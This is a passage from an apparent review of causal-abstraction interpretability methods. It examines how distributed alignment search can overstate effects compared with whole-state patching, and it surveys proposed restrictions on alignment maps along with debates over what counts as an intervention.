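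Sutter and colleagues require the two directions to be "causally independent", but they don't define the term formally. They think two directions usually qualify if they concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the boundary between outputs along the steering direction.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, so it also applies to genuine features. A model that computed a carry might represent it along one direction and the tens digit along another, with later layers connecting the two. The theorem shows that the test is easy to pass, but not that any particular success is false. For gender and verbs, knowing English is enough to tell that the alignment is false. But a carry is supposed to affect the tens digit, so the case against the carry variable depends entirely on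 the experiments. These show that the map found something other than a carry, but Llama could still represent a carry non-linearly.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the example with the gender neuron, copying the woman's entire state into the man's sentence gives (1, −1), and the model outputs "is". Intervening through the learned map produces a change that copying the entire state doesn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this comparison as a general check. Copying the entire state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

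They measure the output by $z$, the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let $g$ be the gradient of $z$ at the midpoint between them. To first order, adding a vector $v$ to the base state changes $z$ by $g \cdot v$. Whole-state patching adds $\Delta$, so its effect is

$$G \approx g \cdot \Delta.$$

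A patch along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

$$e(d) \approx (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

If we split the state into perpendicular directions $d_1, \ldots, d_D$, the effects add up to that of the whole:

$$\sum_j (g \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = g \cdot \Delta.$$

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

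Take a state with two coordinates, where the input changes only the first, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output depends equally on both, so $g = (1, 1)$. The most effective direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$, 22.5° from each.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
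| The direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction (1, 0), along which the input changes the state, has an effect of 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect only because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs have the same value there. The perpendicular direction undoes this movement. So the halfway direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

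The possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $g$. For a positive whole-state effect, the best single direction achieves

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 45° the ratio is 1.207. In the last hidden state of real models, on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two inputs' hidden states has no direct effect on which answer the model prefers, so a DAS patch can have a much larger effect than replacing the whole hidden state.

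### Changing only the objective

DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which falls as the patched model becomes more confident in the source's answer. This loss keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch has reproduced everything the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this causes the excess effect by changing the objective while keeping the model, data and initial directions the same.

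They started with the last hidden state before the output. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, and they call this effect $T$. They trained single directions for 1,168 combinations of model and task, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When they trained with cross-entropy, patching the direction had an effect significantly above $T$ in 1,103 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. When they instead penalized the squared difference between the patch's effect and $T$, the typical effect was within 3% of $T$.

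An objective aimed at $T$ unsurprisingly gets close to $T$. But the same network allows both results, so the size of a DAS effect reflects the objective as much as the network.

On held-out sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested, because the excess is common to all the examples rather than specific to the training set. With twenty names, no single direction reached $T$, but DAS exceeded it with subspaces of 16 or more dimensions. The excess also grew with model size within three model families.

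Earlier in the network, a single location usually carries only part of the signal, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure the whole-state effect $G$ at each location. They tested six small models at different parts of the sentence and every second layer. The effect of DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded $G$ at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Using $T$ as the squared-error target no longer helped much, because $T$ is too large for one location. Using the location's own $G$ as the target brought the effect close to $G$.

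Much of the excess came from attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position, even where whole-state patching leaves attention unchanged. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect. The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B for the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and its negative counterpart with "vile" and "hated". Effects are multiples of $T$. For the whole state, the table gives the larger of its effect when patched alone and the effect it adds when another part of the sentence is also patched.

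| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last hidden state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

From the DAS column alone, "cherished" in layer 10 looks much more important than "sweet" in layer 8. The whole-state column suggests the opposite.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small (the median was $0.04T$), so they would rarely mislead someone looking only for large effects.

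IIA can hide the excess because it measures only whether the answer is right. Once DAS and whole-state patching both get every pair right, their scores are equal even if their effects differ. When whole-state patching makes mistakes, the excess can raise IIA. At about half of the locations where DAS had the larger effect inside the network, its IIA was also significantly higher. This may help explain why the IIA of DAS on Alpaca was higher than the model's own accuracy.

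### CausalGym reconsidered

CausalGym, the benchmark on which Arora and colleagues compared DAS with linear probes, also includes whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores and found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. DAS scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods beat whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 entries, usually by a small margin.

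Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's maps for six models to check whether this lead came from DAS finding better locations. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at DAS's best locations as at its own, so almost the entire lead was excess.

They also found an error in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and the source. It affects the 19 of 29 tasks in which the two sentences can have different numbers of tokens. They corrected it and reran those tasks on five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The linear probes' scores rose to 96% to 100% of the whole-state score, while DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. The error had exaggerated DAS's advantage over probes, but it doesn't explain why DAS outscores the whole state.

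Arora and colleagues' main conclusions about one task still hold. In "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught any", the word "any" depends on the opening "No". They inferred that Pythia-1B passes this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to "caught". Whole-state patching shows the same path. But from layer 6 onward, after the network has moved the information elsewhere, DAS still gives effects of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at "No", where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06.

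### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger result.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and don't treat anything above 1 as extra evidence about the location.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, don't conclude from the learned effect that the network uses the location.

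They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention fixed. The check takes little compute, since it needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, but it can miss effects that arise only through three or more parts of a sentence together. It also measures an effect's size but not whether its direction is right, so a false alignment can pass if its effect is no larger than that of the whole state.

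Tanyel and Ayvaz study tasks where the patched model should give the source's own answer. This is a more serious limit for causal abstraction, where many interchange interventions should give a different answer. For example, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should produce 81, while copying a state that already contains the source's answer would produce 29. In such cases, a correct patch has to do something that whole-state patching doesn't, so an effect beyond that of whole-state patching isn't a warning sign. The same is true of hierarchical equality whenever combining the source's $E_1$ with the base's $E_2$ gives a different answer from the source's.

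## Restricting maps by complexity, downstream use and natural states

Parasite features persist when the alignment map is linear, and sometimes even when it is a rotation. Researchers have therefore looked for other limits, such as penalizing the map's complexity, allowing it only the operations that the next part of the network could perform, or requiring patched states to resemble those that real inputs produce.

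### Complexity budgets

Probing researchers already report accuracy over a range of probe sizes, or add the probe's code length to that of the labels. Sutter and colleagues (2025) did the closest equivalent for interventions by varying the depth and width of their RevNets. In Pythia-410M, the map needed for near-perfect IIA became simpler as the model learned the task, but the largest RevNet's scores don't show this pattern at all.

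Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose the inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether they differ. The algorithm stores $p$ in a variable and compares it with $q$. Network A computes $h_1 = p - q$ and $h_2 = p + q$, and outputs True if $|h_1|$ exceeds 0.5. Network B computes $h_1 = p$ and $h_2 = q$, and outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5, so it is wrong on (1, 1). The table shows the best IIA over all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

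| Permitted maps | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 50% | 75% |
| Rotations, one coordinate per variable | 100% | 75% |
| Any invertible function | 100% | 94% |

When the map can use only single units, B looks better than A because one of B's units stores $p$. Rotating A's coordinates by 45° separates $p$ from $q$, but no rotation improves B. An unrestricted map corrects everything in B except the swap of (1, 1) into itself.

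Measuring description length replaces the curve with a single number, but the ranking still depends on how we encode the map. The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the map plus the number needed to list the pairs on which it fails. The list takes about 16 bits at 50% IIA, 13 bits at 75% and none at 100%. Naming one of two units takes 1 bit, so B's total is 14 bits. For A, any angle between 30° and 60° gives a perfect score, so we can pick one of six evenly spaced directions, which takes less than 3 bits and ranks A well ahead of B. If we store the angle as a 32-bit number instead, A's shortest description uses a single unit and takes 17 bits, so B ranks ahead.

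In language models, a naive complexity penalty would rule out almost every map. Sutter and colleagues trained each map for indirect object identification on a million interventions with two possible answers, and a plain list of those answers takes at most a million bits. Pythia-410M's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions. Specifying a linear subspace with half that many dimensions takes about 262,000 numbers, or 4.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Even the linear map would take more bits to describe than the list, unless the researcher compressed it first, as the variational code does for probes.

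Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a possible template. They measure how much information someone must add to a language model with weights $\theta$ to reach performance $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and performance because they saw no principled way to choose a single level of each. We could apply this to causal abstraction by replacing the program with an alignment map and the performance score with IIA. If the shortest map that reaches a high IIA were no shorter for a trained network than for an untrained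 one, that IIA would be poor evidence that training had produced the algorithm.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for a map, so a researcher can only find upper bounds. A length budget could also admit the map in the 2025 proof. Although this map looks like an enormous lookup table, a short program can reproduce it by running the network on every input until it finds the one that produced a given hidden state. The program would be impossibly slow, so the budget would have to limit running time or count the parameters of a fixed architecture instead.

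Even under a complexity budget, a small map can contain the algorithm being tested. Researchers choose simple algorithms, and checking whether two objects are equal takes very little code. In the earlier example with even numbers, a single RevNet layer did the whole computation. Parasite features require an even simpler map, since the one used to find them adds only three numbers to a rotation. A complexity budget therefore helps prevent memorization but does little to prevent false alignments that have a simple form.

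### What the next component could compute

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) use the network's own architecture to restrict the probe. They propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the hidden state, but with newly trained weights. Such a probe estimates how much information that component could extract. For a final layer consisting of a matrix and a softmax, the principle gives an ordinary linear probe.

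They applied it to syntax, using a probe shaped like an attention head, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. For words with hidden states $r_i$ and $r_j$, the head computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = (Kr_i)^\top Qr_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The probe treats $w_{ij}$ as the strength of the evidence that word $j$ is the parent of word $i$ in the sentence's grammatical tree. To find a tree's probability, it multiplies the weights in that tree and divides the product by the sum of the products for all possible trees. "Dogs bark" has two possible trees. If the weight from "bark" to the root is 0.6 and the weight from "dogs" to "bark" is 0.7, the correct tree's product is 0.42. If the other tree's weights are 0.1 and 0.2, its product is 0.02, and the correct tree has a probability of 0.42/0.44,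 or 95%.

An English sentence contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe could extract most of it:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A more restricted probe with $K = Q$, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. An untrained BERT didn't make the trees extractable in the same way, so the probe was not simply learning syntax by itself. But when Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the formula, no head produced trees that closely resembled the correct ones. The probe measures how much information a head could use, and BERT's heads may use far less.

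For an alignment map, the same rule would allow a variable's coordinates to be only functions that the next component could compute. If the component is just the matrix multiplication with which an attention head or MLP begins, the coordinates must be linear. If it is a whole MLP, they can be non-linear, and the map needs a form that remains invertible. One option is a single RevNet layer,

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

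where $F$ has the same architecture as the MLP. This would exclude the eight-layer RevNets that aligned untrained models, but not the single layer that computed whether a number was even. The result depends on where the researcher decides that a component ends.

Unlike probes, alignment maps also have to write to the network. Transformer components write to the residual stream linearly, so a rule modeled on how they both read and write would permit linear reading along one direction and linear writing along another. It would therefore allow any invertible linear map, and these maps make parasite features easier to find than rotations do. So the principle is a reason to prefer linear maps, but not to prefer rotations among them.

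A stricter rule would use the component's actual weights instead of newly trained ones. In the three-unit network with output weights (0, 2, 1), the map could then read only $2h_2 + h_3$, which excludes the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. But a rotation that reads along (0, 2, 1) also writes along it, so limiting what the map reads doesn't prevent it from activating a dormant unit. Patching from 5 into 1 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the right output, 5, although $h_2$ is 0 on every real input.

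### Patched states and natural states

Another approach restricts the patched states directly. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that real inputs of the intended class produce.

Some divergence from natural states is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius $r$ centered on $(0, 0)$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the center and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape where this cannot happen is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that patched states in the Boundless DAS experiment on prices differed measurably from natural ones.

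They distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. For the later computation $\psi$ and a set of states $X$, they define the behavioral null space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

Moving the state by such a vector never changes the result, so it is harmless to many claims about the computation as a whole. It could still mislead someone studying a step inside $\psi$. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the patch.

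One of their examples is a network that assigns a state to class A if the following score is positive, and to class B otherwise:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common intervention adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a score of 0.5, so the network outputs A. But that score comes entirely from its third term, which is 0 for all four natural states.

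A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a separate context signal to the network. After the patch, a signal above 0.75 switches the answer to C, while in natural states the signal must exceed 1.25. Tests that use only signals below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway" for a behavior from finding "the computational pathway" for it. The patch above supports only the first, weaker claim.

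### Training toward natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent (CL) loss to DAS. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the algorithm's variables already have the values they should have after the swap. The average of these states, $h_{\text{CL}}$, becomes a target for the patched state $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}.$$

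The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. On the price task, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version that applies the loss only within each variable's subspace and drops the DAS loss. The test used artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of states must move to match another. Divergence fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the CL loss, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps trained with the CL loss also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in IIA on new classes, and each 0.1 increase in divergence was associated with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points.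 These differences are modest, and the setting is very simple.

The CL loss can expose some parasite features because it specifies which natural state the patch should produce. When DAS makes a subject's gender control the verb, patching "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" should produce "are". If the targets come from the same dataset, where all subjects are singular, the CL loss pulls the patched state toward one where the model outputs "is", which conflicts with the DAS loss. A check that only asks whether the patched state is natural would accept the patch, since the model can reach the same state from other inputs, as Sutter and colleagues note.

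Sometimes no target exists. For example, the carry algorithm stores the sum of the ones digits and, separately, whether there is a carry. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 leaves a ones sum of 11 with no carry, which never occurs in a real problem. Averages can also be poor targets. In the ReLU network above, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the network assigns it to class B.

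If the map is unrestricted, requiring patched states to stay near natural ones doesn't even exclude alignments from the 2025 proof. In the AND network, the earlier construction sent some swaps to remote states such as (−2, −3). It could have sent every swap that should give True to a point near (0.60, 1.28), the natural state for (1, 1), and every other swap to a point near (0, 0). These points must be distinct to keep the map invertible, but they can be arbitrarily close to the natural states. If the construction always chose a natural state with matching variable values, the patches would also be close to the CL targets.

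### Planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states reveals false successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to check whether the success had depended on them.

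Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a false success as further from natural states than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to natural states. They suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often needed larger changes.

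A test on later layers worked better. It limits each neuron there to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. Its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual.

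DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them when the pathways worked by pushing neurons out of range. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the subspace that carries the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still used planted pathways, even with the penalty. The penalty therefore helps much less when no genuine alignment is available.

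In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended strongly on neurons being out of range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement depended strongly on out-of-range neurons when DAS was kept away from the main directions of variation. These figures can't show that hidden pathways are rare, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of false successes through planted pathways that kept neurons in range.

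### Changes within and between blocks

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger start with an alignment in which each concept already has its own block of coordinates. They prove that an invertible change within each block preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves them if the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any change of coordinates that isn't a combination of these two breaks at least one such abstraction.

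Suppose two binary concepts have one coordinate each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Writing $\oplus$ for exclusive-or, consider the new coordinates

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$. The intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a constant, and reading the first concept requires both coordinates. The map that combined $D_1$ and $D_2$ into "$D_1 = D_2$" mixed variables in the same way, and it made an unrelated circuit look like the tree algorithm for hierarchical equality.

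Changes within a block, however complicated, don't affect the patched state in an interchange intervention, because the intervention replaces the whole block and the inverse map then undoes the change. A complexity limit would therefore need to count only the part of the map that mixes blocks. Even some mixing leaves a concept unchanged. If the concept is $x_1 \oplus x_2$, adding $x_3$ to both coordinates by exclusive-or has no effect on it, because $x_3$ cancels.

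Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between separately trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. The edits worked in all four autoencoders that reconstructed the data accurately, with errors of at most 1.2% on a normalized scale. Six others had failed the reconstruction test. The data were synthetic, and the networks' structure matched the process that generated the data.

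The theorem takes the blocks and the alignment as given, so it can't show that either is right. If DAS has assigned a parasite feature to a block, changes within that block also preserve the parasite feature.

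## The dispute over which restriction is principled

Complexity budgets, architectural limits and checks for natural states come from outside causal abstraction. The definition of $\mathcal{V}$-abstraction allows any class of maps, so a researcher who picks one must justify the choice on other grounds. Some researchers base that justification on how networks encode information, and others on what explanations are for.

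### An assumption about encoding

Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Each class of maps corresponds to a different hypothesis about this encoding. Rotations, for example, correspond to the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction is compatible with all the hypotheses, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

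Interchange interventions can't settle this dispute, because they need a map, and choosing the class of maps already assumes an answer. In the AND network, for example, no linear map aligns the network with the algorithm that stores whether $p = q$. Someone who assumes linear encoding will conclude that the network doesn't compute this equality, but someone who doesn't can reply that the encoding is non-linear and produce a map with an IIA of 100%. Here we can settle the matter by reading the weights, which isn't feasible in a large language model.

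Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several classes of maps, but the results of that comparison also need interpretation. Their results on Pythia-410M favor linear maps only if we already believe that IIA should be low before a model can do the task. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to expect a linear encoding of the features they study can use linear maps, and others may have to balance IIA against the map's complexity.

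Evidence from outside the test can sometimes resolve this circularity. When linear patches failed on the smallest GRUs, Csordás and colleagues could attribute the failure to the maps rather than the algorithm, because a network can't repeat a sequence without storing every token. But few tasks come with such a guarantee. A model doesn't have to compute a carry to add numbers, for example, so a failure to find one is much harder to interpret.

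In 2026, Sutter and colleagues distinguished causally meaningful features from faithful ones. Changing a causally meaningful feature has the effects the algorithm predicts, while a faithful feature accurately represents the reasoning behind the output. Causal abstraction guarantees only that a feature is causally meaningful, and parasite features show that restricting the map to rotations doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the resulting alignment is parasitic. This makes the choice of map class less important, but the check requires judging whether two directions are unrelated, and they define "unrelated" only informally.

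### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on the class of maps, and they build this into their account of computational explanation. They first re-describe the system with an invertible function from some class $\mathcal{C}$, which plays the same role as $\mathcal{V}$. The system implements the algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described system. They call this abstraction under translation. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete without a specified class.

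A permissive class lets us re-describe the variables $(D_1, D_2)$ in their circuit for hierarchical equality as $(D_1,\; D_1 = D_2)$. The circuit then matches the two-step tree, although $D_2$ computes the final answer directly and the output just copies $D_2$. The table shows what we must do to the circuit to match each intervention on the tree.

| Intervention on the tree | Matching change to the circuit | Output of both |
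|---|---|---|
| Set $E_1$ to True | Set $D_1$ to True, make $D_2$ compute $x_3 = x_4$ | $x_3 = x_4$ |
| Set $E_1$ to False | Set $D_1$ to False, make $D_2$ compute $x_3 \ne x_4$ | $x_3 \ne x_4$ |
| Set $E_2$ to True | Make $D_2$ copy $D_1$ | $x_1 = x_2$ |
| Set $E_2$ to False | Make $D_2$ the opposite of $D_1$ | $x_1 \ne x_2$ |

Fixing a variable in the tree means giving $D_2$ a new mechanism in the circuit. To fix $E_2$, we have to connect $D_2$ to $D_1$, although the original circuit has no such connection. The changes still combine correctly. If we set $E_1$ to False and $E_2$ to True, in either order, $D_1$ and $D_2$ both end up False and the circuit outputs False, as the tree does.

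Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the tree relative to a class that includes this map, but they deny that every such claim, even if true, explains much. They likewise treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock. One could try to block the theorem by admitting only "natural" variables, or by requiring an independent account of what the network's states represent. They point out that either move goes beyond interventionism, the view that explaining something means knowing what would change it. The theorem's maps seem to meet that standard fully, because they allow perfect control of the network through the algorithm's variables.

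This control is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who knows which hidden states lead to True and which lead to False can make a network give either answer, and can describe those choices with the variables of any algorithm. The guarantee also covers only the inputs used to build the map, which is why the map for the AND network failed on a noisy input. As Zaghw and colleagues note, agreement under corresponding interventions isn't enough to establish where a system represents each variable.

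Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with multilayer reversible networks (RevNets). If so, triviality might be mostly a theoretical worry. But the RevNets failed mainly with the algorithm that copies $x_1$, and they succeeded with both equality algorithms and with indirect object identification.

### Prediction on new inputs

According to Geiger and colleagues, a claim of implementation is explanatory when it helps to predict behavior nobody has observed yet. We usually want to know how a system will handle new inputs, how further training will change it, and how it will perform on a task whose boundaries are vague. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by following the tree, we can expect the child to manage with arrows too, provided the child can tell whether two arrows match. Geiger and colleagues cite a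 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which causal variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would do on variants of a task. For instance, a question about prices might switch to Turkish lira.

The tree and the circuit give the same answers on all 16 inputs of 0s and 1s, so we have to look at other behavior, such as errors, to tell which one a system follows. Suppose the mechanism for $E_2$ goes wrong when $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. The tree then fails on four inputs, one for each first pair. $D_2$ has a separate entry for each of the 16 inputs, so one wrong entry causes only one failure. The two also differ in how they learn, because a system that follows the tree can combine a newly learned second pair with any first pair. These different predictions give us a reason to deny that the circuit works like the tree, even though a map aligns them perfectly.

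The better explanation sometimes has the lower IIA. For example, a network might follow the tree but treat one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in matches the network perfectly, so relative to that algorithm the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler tree may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair.

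However, testing maps on new inputs is better for rejecting individual maps than for choosing between linear and non-linear ones, because some maps of each type pass and others fail. The non-linear RevNet alignment with the untrained Pythia-410M failed on new names, but the linear parasite feature that made a review's subject control its sentiment worked on new words. In the smallest GRUs, a non-linear edit succeeded on new sequences where linear patches failed.

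A researcher could still compare classes of maps by fitting one map from each and testing which performs best on held-out inputs, much as Thobani and colleagues did for brains. That would be a principled way to choose a class, but the result would apply only to the network, algorithm and inputs tested.

The choice of inputs matters even when the map is as simple as possible. In the earlier example, the model's output depends on $x_1$ alone. The algorithm with $x_2$ as the cause is wrong, but it passes if the two inputs are always equal. Intervening on the step between input and output doesn't expose the error either, since setting that step to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the outputs of both the model and the algorithm to 1.

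If we added the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the explanation, its predictions would be correct, but it would still give the wrong cause. The map here only matches network variables to algorithm variables, so no limit on complexity would exclude it. Accurate predictions on all the inputs we care about are therefore not enough to show that we have the mechanism right.

### When a change counts as an intervention

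A related problem arises before anyone chooses a map. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) ask when something we do to a system counts as an intervention on a particular variable. In their opening dialogue, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, $A$ and $B$, and Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$. If she is right, setting $B$ to 5 should leave the distribution of $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. He keeps trying until $A$ keeps its old distribution, and she takes this as confirmation that $A$ causes $B$.

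Sofia counts an action as an intervention only if the result matches her model. Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could have used the same rule to "confirm" that belief. Jørgensen and colleagues show that under this rule, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the ordinary data.

The rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that look reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
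2. One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we consider.
4. An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out.

Suppose an action that changes the system counts as intervention $d$. Its result fits the graph by requirement 4, so the model predicts exactly this result for some intervention $b$, perhaps one on every variable at once. Requirement 3 lets us consider $b$ without changing the status of $d$. The action then also counts as $b$ by requirement 1, so $d$ and $b$ must have the same predicted result by requirement 2. The action can therefore count as $d$ only if its result matches the prediction for $d$.

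To avoid this problem, we have to give up at least one requirement. One option is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable to the desired value, but whether a model is correct then depends on how we measure simplicity. In one example, a person can go left or right, and each side has three positions. The rewards on the left are +1, −1 and +1, and a model predicts that going left gives +1 two times out of three. If the simplest action is the least specific one, going left means picking one of the three positions at random, and the model is correct. If the simplest action is the shortest walk, going left means always going to the nearest position, where the reward is −1, and the model is wrong. Complexity budgets for alignment maps have the same weakness, since a different budget or encoding can reverse the ranking of two networks.

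Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that causal abstraction leads to a regress. It explains interventions on high-level variables through interventions on lower-level ones, which seem to need explaining at a still lower level. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, which are themselves causal models and where it is clear what it means to overwrite an activation.

This exception doesn't obviously extend to the coordinates of a learned map. A swap through $\phi$ can overwrite every activation in a layer, and the map alone determines the new values. In the proof of the 2025 theorem, the inverse map sends each swap to a hidden state chosen because it produces the predicted output. This is very close to Sofia's rule. The difference is that a researcher can fix the map before trying new inputs. The map then determines the result of each swap, and the network's output may contradict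 the algorithm.

### A test on systems with known explanations

A measure of abstraction is hard to judge on a language model because nobody knows for certain which algorithm the model follows. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead used ten simulated systems with generally accepted high-level explanations. These include a gas of particles described by gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502 processor. The team built the map for each system by hand, then created invalid versions by changing a model, the map or the conditions under which the explanation holds.

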